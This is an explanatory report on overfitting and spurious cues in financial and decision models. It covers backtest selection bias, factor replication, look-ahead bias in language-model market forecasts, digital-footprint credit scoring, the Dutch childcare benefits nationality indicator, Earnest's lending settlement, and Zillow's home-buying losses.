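Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years of monthly, normally distributed returns. If the researcher tested no other strategies, the benchmark is zero and the confidence is 98.5%. If the strategy was the best of 45 independent ones whose ratios differed only by chance, the benchmark is 1 and the confidence falls to 50%. The strategy would then need a ratio of about 1.8 to reach 95%.

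The calculation depends on an accurate count of the trials, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. The count can be hard to establish, because an analyst may have borrowed a rule that other people kept after discarding hundreds that failed. Fund companies add to the problem when they close funds that perform badly, which leaves investors with records of only the funds that survived.

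### Do published patterns last?

A factor is a characteristic of companies, such as a low share price relative to their assets, that researchers link to higher returns. Researchers usually test a factor with a t-statistic, which is its average return divided by the standard error, and have traditionally counted values above about 2 as a pass. A Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.2, so it would pass. If researchers tested 45 worthless factors, the best one would often pass by chance.

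In 2016, Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted 316 published factors and argued that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3. They concluded that most claimed findings in the field are probably false. By the formula above, the best of about 420 independent worthless ideas would have an expected t-statistic of 3. Whether the higher threshold is strict enough depends on how many failed ideas researchers never published.

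McLean and Pontiff (2016) tracked 97 published predictors of stock returns beyond the data used in the original studies. Compared with returns in the original data, returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selecting lucky results and attribute the further fall to investors trading on the published findings. The size of the first fall suggests that most of the predictors were not flukes, because a pure fluke should have lost nearly all its return as soon as the original data ended.

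Strategies that nobody has reviewed seem to do worse. Quantopian ran a website where the public could write and backtest trading programs. In 2016, its researchers compared the backtests of 888 programs with at least six months of later performance. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratio. Noise accounts for part of this weak relationship, since a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard deviation of about 1.4 even if the strategy never changes. But the researchers also found a larger gap between backtest and later performance for programs that had been backtested more often, which is explained by overfitting rather than by noise in the later results.

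Other researchers dispute that published factors face a replication crisis. In 2022, Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt a large collection of published predictors and reproduced nearly all of those that had been clearly significant in the original papers. This shows that the original calculations were mostly right, but repeating them on the same historical data will reproduce lucky patterns too. A 2023 study by Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen better addresses the concern that researchers selected lucky patterns. They examined 153 factors in 93 countries, many of which the original studies had not covered, and found that most of the factors replicated. They also argue that many factors are variations on a few themes, so hundreds of published factors don't amount to hundreds of independent attempts.

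These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a factor can be real and still return less than half of what its discoverers reported, and trading costs may wipe out what remains. Researchers mostly disagree about how many unpublished tests to assume and how plausible a factor was before anyone tested it. They can't settle either question with price data.

### Factors created by the wrong controls

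López de Prado has since argued, in his 2023 book *Causal Factor Investing*, that counting trials is not enough. Researchers often estimate a factor's effect with a regression that includes control variables, and they may choose the controls that give the best fit. If a control is a collider, meaning that both the factor and the return affect it, including it makes the two appear linked when they are not.

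As a simple example, suppose a factor F and a stock return R are unrelated, and that both push up a third quantity, C, such as the attention a company gets from investors:

C = F + R + noise

If F, R and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, a regression of R on F alone finds nothing. With C included, the regression gives

R = −0.5 × F + 0.5 × C

and explains half the variation in returns. The improvement is easy to understand. If attention is high and F is low, the return was probably high. But the regression appears to show that F lowers returns, and a researcher who chooses controls by how well the regression fits would prefer this version. More data would only make the false coefficient more precise. A second country would confirm it if C worked the same way there, so replication doesn't protect against this error as it does against luck.

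A proper forecast can't use a control that depends on a return that hasn't occurred yet, which is a good reason to use only controls measured in advance. But an earlier control can still be a collider if it depends on both the factor and something else that drives later returns, such as what well-informed investors have found out. F and C together then predict returns, and an investor who trades on both may profit. Because F alone predicts nothing, an investor won't profit from treating its coefficient as a reason to sell every company with a high F.

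The algebra proves that choosing the wrong control variables can create false factors, but finding out how many published factors arose this way would mean re-examining each one. Many come from sorting companies by one characteristic and comparing their returns, which involves no control variables. Where controls are used, choosing them correctly requires knowing what causes what in the stock market, where experts disagree and experiments are rarely possible. A researcher with the wrong causal theory could leave out a variable that should have been included and create a different false factor.

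### Language models and old news

A backtest should use only information that was available at the time. A language model trained in 2024 can't meet this condition in a backtest on 2020, because its training data include later reports of what happened. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, a form of data leakage. A model that relies on remembered outcomes has learned a shortcut in the strict sense, because it has no such memory of events after its training data end.

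On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date July 29, 2020. They asked whether the price had gone up or down, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

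They repeated this for many companies and dates and added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to measure recall. Average recall was well above zero for dates before the model's December 2023 cutoff and close to zero immediately afterward.

To test whether recall affected ordinary forecasts, Gao and colleagues gave the model news headlines and had it judge whether each was good or bad for the company's stock. Each step up in the model's rating, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect grew by 0.067 points, about a third, for every standard deviation of extra recall. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall no longer made a significant difference, but this is limited evidence because recall was near zero for almost every company that year, which left little variation to measure. More direct evidence comes from before the cutoff,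 when the model's recalled direction predicted returns even without a headline.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on thousands of days before and after the model's training cutoff in October 2023.

| GPT-4o on the S&P 500 | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, date only | 0.61% | 16.87% |
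| Average error, with the previous two days' levels | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Correct direction, date only | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Correct direction, with the previous two days' levels | 80.8% | 54.4% |

The second row shows how easily an evaluation can miss the problem. Given the previous two days' levels, GPT-4o was almost as accurate after its cutoff as before it, because an index rarely moves far in a day, so repeating yesterday's level is a good guess. The difference still shows only in how accurately it predicts the direction of the move, which is what a trader needs to predict.

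Models can also recall later events without being prompted to. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, but it did not exist at the time of the calls, so the model could not have got it from the transcripts.

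### Telling the model to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 when predicting whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterward. The instruction had no visible effect, since 98.0% is far too high for real forecasts. They contrast this with 40% accuracy after the model's actual training cutoff, but that figure is weaker evidence because it comes from only about six quarters, and GPT-4o was right every time in that period about whether growth would rise or fall.

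Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further and argue that no prompt can separate skill from memory within the training period. Even if accuracy fell after such an instruction, the model might only be imitating a less informed forecaster. Researchers can still use the model for tasks where later events can't affect the answer, such as extracting a number from a document. Judging whether an article is optimistic may not be such a task, because knowledge of later events can affect the model's judgment. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, argues by contrast that economists can manage the leak by choosing the model and research design carefully.

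### Hiding the company's name

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company. They then removed the cue by replacing the names of the company and its main products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. A simulated portfolio bought shares in companies with good news and bet against those with bad news. The table shows its average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs. One set of headlines came from the web, and the other, which covered larger companies, came from Thomson Reuters.

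| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Web | After cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | After cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Hiding the company names raised GPT-3.5's returns before the cutoff, when it should have lowered them if the model had profited mainly from recalling how the stocks performed. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about a company distracted the model from the headline, and that this distraction reduced returns more than look-ahead bias raised them.

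One of their examples suggests that the distraction can come from knowledge of later events. When Pfizer agreed to buy the drug company Allergan, GPT-3.5 called the headline bad news for Allergan with the name shown and good news with it hidden. The shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. With the name shown, the model may have been recalling that later fall. The comparison therefore measures the net effect of recall and distraction, and a higher return with names hidden doesn't show that recall was absent.

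Hiding names also fails when the rest of the text identifies the company. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from parts of investor calls, and a language model still identified 70% of the companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in a transcript from the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. A short headline contains fewer clues than a long transcript, so this is a smaller problem for Glasserman and Lin's test.

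### Models with no later data

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text written before the period being tested. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this with a series of small models and compared them with ordinary ones on 61,290 daily news headlines from 2014 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in the DatedGPT models' rating of the news was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher, compared with 29.5 and 26.1 for two ordinary models of the same type.

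This is good evidence that headlines contain useful information and that the link between a model's ratings and later returns isn't due entirely to memory. It doesn't measure how much look-ahead bias the ordinary models had, because the models also differed in size and training. A larger ordinary model might have interpreted the headlines better while also relying on recall.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to reduce recall in existing models without retraining them. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts for each word it produces. One prompt contains the financial data, while the other leaves the data out and encourages the model to recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the two sets of scores for the next word:

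adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from recall

The strength of the correction, α, rises when the model is unusually confident about a particular company and date. Li and colleagues tested this in a simulation that started with $100,000 and traded one stock from 2010 to 2020. The table gives the final values, in thousands of dollars, for the model Qwen2.5-14B.

| Stock | Buying and holding | Original model | Model with FinCAD |
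|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

The final value fell by an average of 45%, but was almost unchanged in a test on 2025, which is after the model's cutoff. It also fell much less for a less prominent company, which is consistent with the method removing memorized outcomes.

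The original model did worse than simply holding the stock in all five cases, so its backtest profits did not require any memory of particular days. The result is also less clear because these stocks rose enormously over the decade, so any change that made the model hold less of them would have cut its profits. The effect in 2025 is small partly because α is designed to fall toward zero when the model has nothing to recall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate how much of a change in profit comes from memory and how much from reasoning. They tested only fairly small models, with one random seed per condition.

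Their ranking test is more useful for choosing between models. Across eleven models trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the average correlation between the models' rankings for 2010–2020 and for 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.55 when they hid company names and to 0.48 when they gave a stronger instruction not to look ahead. But the gain from FinCAD disappeared when they left out one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

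### Trading live

Live trading removes look-ahead bias because a model cannot have memorized future prices. Comparing live results with results on old data requires knowing when the model's knowledge actually ends. *FinCutBench* (2026) tries to establish that date with monthly questions about financial facts.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) ran trading systems based on language models in live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that they often beat a buy-and-hold strategy, although no model or system was consistently best. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), another live test, found that models' results on conventional evaluations did not match how well they traded.

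However, live tests bring back the problem of selection because they are usually short and include many competitors. If ten worthless systems trade for two months, the formula of Bailey and colleagues gives an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.9 for the best of them. That would look extraordinary to an investor who did not adjust for the length of the test or the number of entrants.

### What investors have lost

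Researchers have measured how much worse strategies perform after a backtest, but these measurements don't show how much investors lost. McLean and Pontiff calculated returns on hypothetical portfolios, and the language-model backtests used simulated money. Measuring the cost of overfitting would require knowing which real funds relied on overfitted backtests, how much money they attracted and what the investors would otherwise have done with it.

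Jonathan Borwein, one of the mathematicians who derived the formula for the best of N strategies, made the largest claim about losses. In the University of Newcastle's *'Smoke and mirrors’ strategy costing Mum and Dad investors billions* (2014), he said that financial advisers were costing small investors hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The formula can't support that figure because it doesn't include how much money people invested on the basis of bad backtests. In the published paper, Bailey and colleagues say only that overfitting "may be one of several reasons" why so many quantitative funds appear to fail.

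In the Financial Times article *When use of pseudo-maths adds up to fraud*, Foley (2014) wrote that the mathematicians had made the case that the vast majority of claims for quantitative strategies were false. The mathematicians were more cautious about motives, and wrote that most analysts and fund managers probably believe in their backtests.

A worthless strategy is likely to lose investors money even if it breaks even before costs. An investor who puts $1 million into a fund with no skill and a 2% annual fee pays $20,000 a year for nothing, and also bears the fund's trading costs and risk. Estimating the industry-wide total would require an estimate of how many funds have no skill, which is rarely possible from a few years of returns.

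## Which correlations have misled models of credit, fraud and house prices?

None of the following cases is a demonstrated shortcut, although lending and fraud records can easily contain false patterns. Lenders and fraud investigators have used cues such as a customer's email provider, the default rate at an applicant's college and whether a parent is a Dutch citizen. Some of these cues predicted well, and authorities objected to two of them because of the people they penalized, not because they had stopped working. The property company Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses in 2021. It blamed unpredictable prices and didn't name a faulty cue.

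### Missing outcomes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a fraud investigator learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone checks it. Traders, by contrast, can look up what happened to every stock, including those they didn't buy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of applicants with a poor credit score would default, compared with 5% of those with a good score. The lender accepts everyone with a good score, but accepts applicants with a poor score only if a relative guarantees the loan, and 3% of those borrowers default. In the lender's records, borrowers with poor scores therefore default less often than those with good scores. A model trained on these records without data on the guarantees would rate people with poor scores as safer, much as the asthma rule made a dangerous condition look protective. An internal test would not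 reveal the error, because it also contains only accepted applicants.

Fraud data have a similar gap. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims from citizens and 10,000 from foreigners, and 5% of the claims in each group contain errors. It checks a random 500 of the citizens' claims and 2,000 of the foreigners', and finds 25 and 100 errors. If it records every unchecked claim as correct, foreigners appear to make four times as many errors (1% against 0.25%). A model trained on these records will send more foreigners for checking, which increases the apparent difference in the next year's data. Training only on the checked claims would solve the problem here, but not if investigators had picked claims that looked suspicious.

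People can also change a cue once it affects a decision. A borrower who hears that a lender distrusts a certain email provider can open an email account with another provider in minutes, whereas a patient has no reason to tamper with the tag on an X-ray.

### Phones, email addresses and capital letters

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was a short loan. A purchase counted as a default if the customer ignored three reminders. The shop also recorded customers' digital footprints, the researchers' term for the traces people leave simply by visiting or registering on a website.

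For the 254,808 purchases where the customer had a credit bureau score, the average default rate was 0.94%. It varied widely with the footprint.

| Higher-risk trace | Default rate | Lower-risk trace | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered on a mobile phone | 2.14% | Ordered on a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Android device | 1.79% | Apple iOS device | 1.07% |
| Yahoo email address | 1.96% | T-Online email address | 0.51% |
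| Ordered between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% | Ordered between noon and 6 p.m. | 0.89% |
| Name or address typed in lower case | 2.14% | Capital letters used | 0.84% |
| Mistake in typing the email address | 5.09% | No mistake | 0.88% |

T-Online addresses came with a relatively expensive internet package, while Yahoo addresses were free. Android users with a Yahoo address had a default rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.69% for customers in the worst tenth of credit bureau scores. A model using only the digital footprint, which included device type and email provider, had an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.683 for the bureau score. Because the footprint and the bureau score were almost unrelated, combining them raised the AUC to 0.736.

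To check for overfitting, Berg and colleagues repeatedly split the purchases in half at random, trained a model on one half and tested it on the other. The footprint's AUC fell by less than 0.01. This is still an internal test, because both halves come from the same shop and the same 15 months.

Changes in bureau scores are better evidence that the footprint reflects something about a customer's finances. Among customers who returned to the shop, those whose footprint had looked riskier than their bureau score tended to have a lower score than before. A quirk of the shop's own records would be unlikely to predict that drop.

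The results describe only customers who passed the shop's screening, which used the bureau score and the footprint to exclude anyone with a predicted default rate above 10%. *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"* (Wang, 2019) called sample selection a minor issue. That seems reasonable for the average customer, since the cut-off was more than ten times the average default rate. But the data provide little evidence of how well the cues would sort the riskiest applicants, whom a lender may most want to assess.

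### When customers learn the rule

Capitalization could quickly stop being useful for predicting defaults. About 8% of the customers typed their name or address in lower case, and 2.14% of them defaulted, compared with 0.84% of those who used capitals. If the lower-case group started using capitals and nothing else about them changed, the shop would have just as many defaults, but the default rate among people who used capitals would rise to 0.94%, the average for all customers.

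Fraudsters have the most to gain from such changes. Between 10% and 15% of the defaults were fraud, and in these cases the email address more often contained a number. Berg and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that fraudsters create many addresses by adding consecutive numbers to the same string of letters. A fraudster who knew the shop looked for this could easily stop.

According to Berg and colleagues, a cue's future value depends on how much it costs a risky customer to imitate a safe one. If imitation is free, everyone ends up looking the same, but a cue that is expensive to imitate, such as owning a new phone, may stay useful or even become more so. Cues can also lose value without any deception. Only 11% of the orders came from mobile phones, so a mobile order set a customer apart more than it would if nearly everyone shopped by phone.

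In the published version of their study, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) report that using the footprint reduced default rates. The cues are unstable in principle, but the study contains no report that they failed, and none of this proves that the shop's model relied on a shortcut.

The footprint may also act as a proxy for traits that lenders are legally barred from using. Berg and colleagues cite research showing that owning an Apple iOS device is one of the best predictors of a high income, which plausibly explains its link with repayment. But people's choice of phone and email provider can also vary with age or ethnicity. When the researchers added age, region and month to the model, the T-Online effect shrank by about a quarter, from −0.35 to −0.27 on the log-odds scale. They also found that the footprint predicted default about equally well for men and women. That doesn't show equal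 treatment, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still reject far more people from one of them. The study had no comparable check for ethnicity or national origin.

### Nationality in the Dutch benefits system

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare benefit, which the tax authority's benefits office pays before checking whether the claim is correct. The Dutch data protection authority's report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020) describes how the office focused increasingly on fraud from 2011, partly because of political decisions. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. By 2019, the media and parliament were investigating reports that the office had wrongly treated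 parents as fraudsters, some of whom had to repay thousands of euros.

*Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority's decision to fine the finance minister, describes a self-learning algorithm that, from 2013, used dozens of indicators to estimate the risk that an application was incorrect. Each month, employees manually checked the 100 applications with the highest risk scores. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In combination with other indicators, not being a Dutch citizen could raise the score enough to trigger a check.

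The office had added this indicator because of what it found in earlier checks. If those checks had concentrated on foreigners, the office would have found more errors among foreigners even if everyone made errors equally often, as in the invented example above. It is unclear whether that happened. The minister admitted that the office had no proper, objective basis for the indicator.

The data protection authority objected that the indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory. Foreigners who live legally in the Netherlands can receive the benefit, so citizenship alone doesn't determine whether a claim is valid. The authority suggested a more precise indicator combining nationality with registration or a residence permit. Its objection doesn't depend on how well citizenship predicted errors, so the case establishes unlawful discrimination, but a spurious correlation is only suspected. The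 office could have tested for a spurious correlation by checking a random sample of applications, regardless of their scores, and comparing the error rates of citizens and foreigners.

A tip-off in April 2017 led the authority to start its investigation. That July, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office withdrew this answer, saying it was incorrect or incomplete.

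### What the staff did without the model

The model's share of the harm is hard to measure, and nationality also put parents under suspicion in other ways. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 3,100 during the 31 months for which the authority confirmed that it used the citizenship indicator. Staff also searched the office's databases by nationality. In 2014, they requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and the results included 6,074 people who had applied for the childcare benefit. These numbers give some idea of how far suspicion spread beyond the model, although a search is less serious than a manual check.

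The model's indicator did not affect dual nationals, because the model treated them as Dutch, but the staff also searched for second nationalities. They ran 213 searches between May 2018 and February 2019 and requested nationality in every one. The data protection authority found that the searches did not support the idea that nationality was relevant to detecting organized fraud.

WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that managers or internal guidance had told tax staff to use nationality and appearance when judging fraud risk. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, being on the tax authority's fraud blacklist also raised a parent's score in the childcare benefits system. The score could therefore present an official's earlier suspicion as evidence, much as the Epic sepsis model did with doctors' orders.

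The model selected applications for checking, but people and the law determined what happened next. In 2017, the National Ombudsman concluded that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. According to the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, an official advisory committee later used the term "institutional bias" and found that the office had deliberately gone beyond the limits of enforcement. Removing nationality from the model would also not have changed how officials and courts interpreted the law. For years, they read it so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit.

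The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for keeping records of second nationalities, using citizenship in the model and searching by nationality. In April 2022, it imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over the blacklist. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that the list contained 270,000 people and covered more than childcare benefits, so this fine doesn't measure the harm the model did. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the money from the first would return to the budget that funds the tax authority.

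Compensation has cost much more than the two fines. The government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, and 215 such payments would equal the fines combined. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in early 2021.

### Accurate but unlawful

The Dutch model used citizenship directly. A model can also discriminate through a proxy, a feature that correlates with a protected trait. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code that correlates with nationality or ethnicity.

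A discriminatory proxy is different from a spurious correlation. A lender can detect a spurious correlation by checking whether the cue still predicts default among new borrowers in other places and years. That check can miss a discriminatory proxy, because a cue that predicts default reliably everywhere may still be unlawful, and its reliability means that the disparity will last. To detect the proxy, the lender has to compare how the model treats different groups and look for an alternative that predicts about as well with less disparity. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent the disparity, as the health-care model that predicted spending showed.

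The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made allegations of this kind against Earnest, a student lender, in a settlement dated July 10, 2025, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The office objected to Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with each college, which the US Department of Education publishes. Until September 2017, Earnest used this rate to score people who wanted to refinance their student loans.

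Suppose 15% of borrowers from one college default, compared with 5% from another. A college's default rate can predict risk correctly on average, but 85% of the first college's borrowers still repay. If that college has many Black students, its reliable borrowers may get worse terms partly because of their classmates' defaults. The state alleged that the default-rate variable made Earnest's model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

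It alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its variables were predictive, and had not tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. It did not claim that the variable had failed to predict default. People had chosen this model's variables and weights, so the Cohort Default Rate was not a shortcut that an algorithm had discovered. Earnest also made a policy decision, in place until June 2023, to automatically refuse anyone without at least a green card before assessing their ability to repay.

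The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions, which is closer to machine learning. Until 2018, employees could overrule the refinancing model without a written policy on exceptions, and internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases. Past decisions are a poor proxy label for a borrower's ability to repay. A model that learns to copy them can reproduce the effect of the college variable without using it, if other inputs, such as the applicant's degree, reveal similar information.

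Rejected applicants would have had trouble spotting the problem. Employees chose the official reason for a refusal from a menu that, in some versions, left out some educational variables. If the real reason was missing, they picked another.

Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. It agreed to test its models annually for unfair effects and to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a ranking of schools. It also agreed not to ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. Berg and colleagues had listed Earnest among the lenders that publicly said they used digital footprints.

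*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the settlement as an example of states acting while federal enforcement was shrinking. The case provides no evidence about the financial cost of an unstable variable, because the state did not attribute any losses on Earnest's loans to the variables it challenged.

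### The houses Zillow bought

Zillow Offers bought homes directly from owners to resell. To make an offer, Zillow had to forecast what the home would sell for several months later. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing the business.

Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought, for a total of $544 million to $569 million. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so the write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. By this rough comparison, an average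 error of about 8% was enough to cause the write-down.

Zillow planned to cut a quarter of its staff. Michigan Public reported a workforce of more than 6,400 and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported roughly 8,000, so the cuts would have affected about 1,600 to 2,000 people.

Chief executive Rich Barton said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also quotes the explanation that making the business consistently profitable would have required too much capital for too low a return. The decision to close the business therefore depended on more than the model's accuracy.

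The housing market may have changed after Zillow's model learned from it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Zillow struggled to read the pandemic housing market and overpaid. When prices have been rising quickly, recent growth helps predict next month's prices until the growth slows. A model that relied on recent growth could then make large errors, just as a driving model can go wrong by predicting that the car will keep doing what it has just done. But recent prices are relevant to future prices, so this would be concept shift and not necessarily a shortcut.

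Sellers may also have taken advantage of the model's mistakes. An owner knows about the damp basement or the noisy neighbors and can refuse a low offer. Suppose every home is worth $400,000 and the model is equally likely to offer $380,000, $400,000 or $420,000. The model's average error is zero, but if owners accept only the two higher offers, the company overpays by an average of $10,000. This is another case of selective outcomes, since the company resells only the homes whose owners accepted. Sellers would have had this advantage before 2021 too, so it doesn't explain the sudden loss by itself. But it could have made a market change worse, because larger errors lead to larger overpayments. In the example, doubling the model's errors would raise the average overpayment to $20,000.

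A third possibility is that managers raised the model's offers in order to buy more homes, as shareholders alleged in a lawsuit against Zillow. The company bought three times as many homes as it sold that quarter, but a backlog of unsold homes doesn't show that anyone overruled the model on price. Krechevsky (2021) reports in *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* that Zillow blamed its lower-than-forecast sales revenue on limited capacity to renovate and resell homes.

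More than one of these explanations could be true, and Zillow's statement that it paid too much fits all of them. To separate them, an investigator would need the model's original valuation, the final offer and the eventual sale price of each home, including homes whose owners refused Zillow's offer. If the original valuations were accurate and the final offers too high, managers were probably at fault. If the model was accurate overall but too high for the homes Zillow bought, owners were probably more likely to sell when it overvalued their homes. If its errors grew at the same time for homes that Zillow did and didn't buy, a market change is the more likely cause.

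Even that would not show that the model relied on a shortcut, because showing this would require testing a particular input. In its public explanation, Zillow described the errors in its forecasts but not the inputs that produced them.

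## What have these failures cost?

Researchers have proved that an X-ray model used the hospital where an X-ray was taken to predict pneumonia, but the model was a prototype and caused no recorded harm. Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses it had overpaid for, but nobody has shown that a shortcut caused any of the loss. Most of the other well-documented shortcuts also have no recorded harm or loss. None of the serious harms or large losses in the other cases has been shown to come from a shortcut, and some didn't involve one.

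### Five kinds of cost

A failing model can injure people or worsen their care, lose its owner money, lead to legal penalties and compensation, waste staff time on false alarms, and produce unusable research. Attributing harm to the model means estimating what would have happened without it. Attributing harm to one cue is harder, because it means estimating what the same model would have done without that cue.

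Injuries and worse care are hard to trace to a shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's X-ray model misses 40 cases of pneumonia in a year. When an investigator reruns it with the hospital's tag hidden in the images, it catches 15 of the 40 but misses 5 it had caught before. Doctors had recognized 12 of the 15 anyway from the patients' symptoms. The tag therefore delayed treatment for at most three patients, and it may have helped up to five. Even this calculation requires the original images, the same version of the model and each patient's later history. Without them, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model mattered at all. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, point out that a patient can die while using a device without the device causing the death, and that even a death caused by the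 device may have nothing to do with its AI.

Companies usually report losses for a whole business, so the figures combine the effects of a model's errors with those of managers' decisions and changes in the market. Some losses never appear in the accounts, such as the interest a lender would have earned from reliable borrowers it rejected.

Legal penalties are easier to connect to a cue, because a regulator may name it, as the Dutch data protection authority did with citizenship. But the size of a penalty is a poor measure of harm, since one fine or settlement often covers several practices.

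A shortcut adds only the false alarms beyond those a similar detector without it would raise. The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold the hospital chose. Even when the number is known, the staff time they take is hard to estimate. In the University of Michigan's evaluation, the original Epic sepsis model flagged 6,128 hospital stays in which the patient did not have sepsis. If each stay produced one alert, dismissing them all would take 17 hours at 10 seconds each, or about 1,020 hours at 10 minutes each. A correct alert can also waste time if it tells a doctor about a patient she is already treating, but a count of false alarms leaves this out.

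Flawed research wastes the time of the people who did it and of anyone who builds on it. The work is rarely a total loss, because other researchers may still be able to use the data or code. Many flawed papers have several faults, so removing a false cue would not necessarily make them usable.

### The main cases compared

The table gives one figure for each case that has one. The figures measure different things, so they can't be added up.

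| System | In use? | False cue | Evidence | Recorded cost | Can the cost be assigned to the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-ray model | Research only | Hospital that took the film | Demonstrated | None | No cost recorded |
| COVID-19 imaging models | Research | Source of the image, markers, borders | Demonstrated in some | None of 61 reviewed papers fit for clinical use | Only partly; most had other flaws |
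| Pneumonia risk models | Kept out of the clinical trial | History of asthma | Visible in a readable model, inferred for neural networks | 0.09 of AUC given up by avoiding neural networks | Partly; the team also feared errors it could not see |
| Care-management model | Yes | None; spending was a proxy label | Label error demonstrated, not a shortcut | Black patients at the cut-off had 26.3% more chronic conditions | Largely to the label; effect on health unknown |
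| Original Epic sepsis model | Yes | Doctors' orders | Demonstrated, size uncertain | 6,128 stays flagged without sepsis | No |
| Uber test car | Road tests | Possibly the lack of a crosswalk | Not tested | One death | No; investigators blamed other causes |
| PlanT 2.0 driving planner | Simulation only | Traffic cones | Demonstrated | None | No cost recorded |
| Heartbleed attack detector | Research only | Connection that the attacking tool kept open | Demonstrated | None | No cost recorded |
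| CylancePROTECT antivirus | Yes | Features of a trusted program | Demonstrated, but perhaps designed and not learned | None | No cost recorded |
| Language models tested on old market data | Research | Memory of later events | Demonstrated | None; simulated money | No cost recorded |
| Published predictors of stock returns | Hypothetical portfolios | Chance patterns | Overfitting, not a shortcut | Returns 26% lower after the original data ended | At most 26% |
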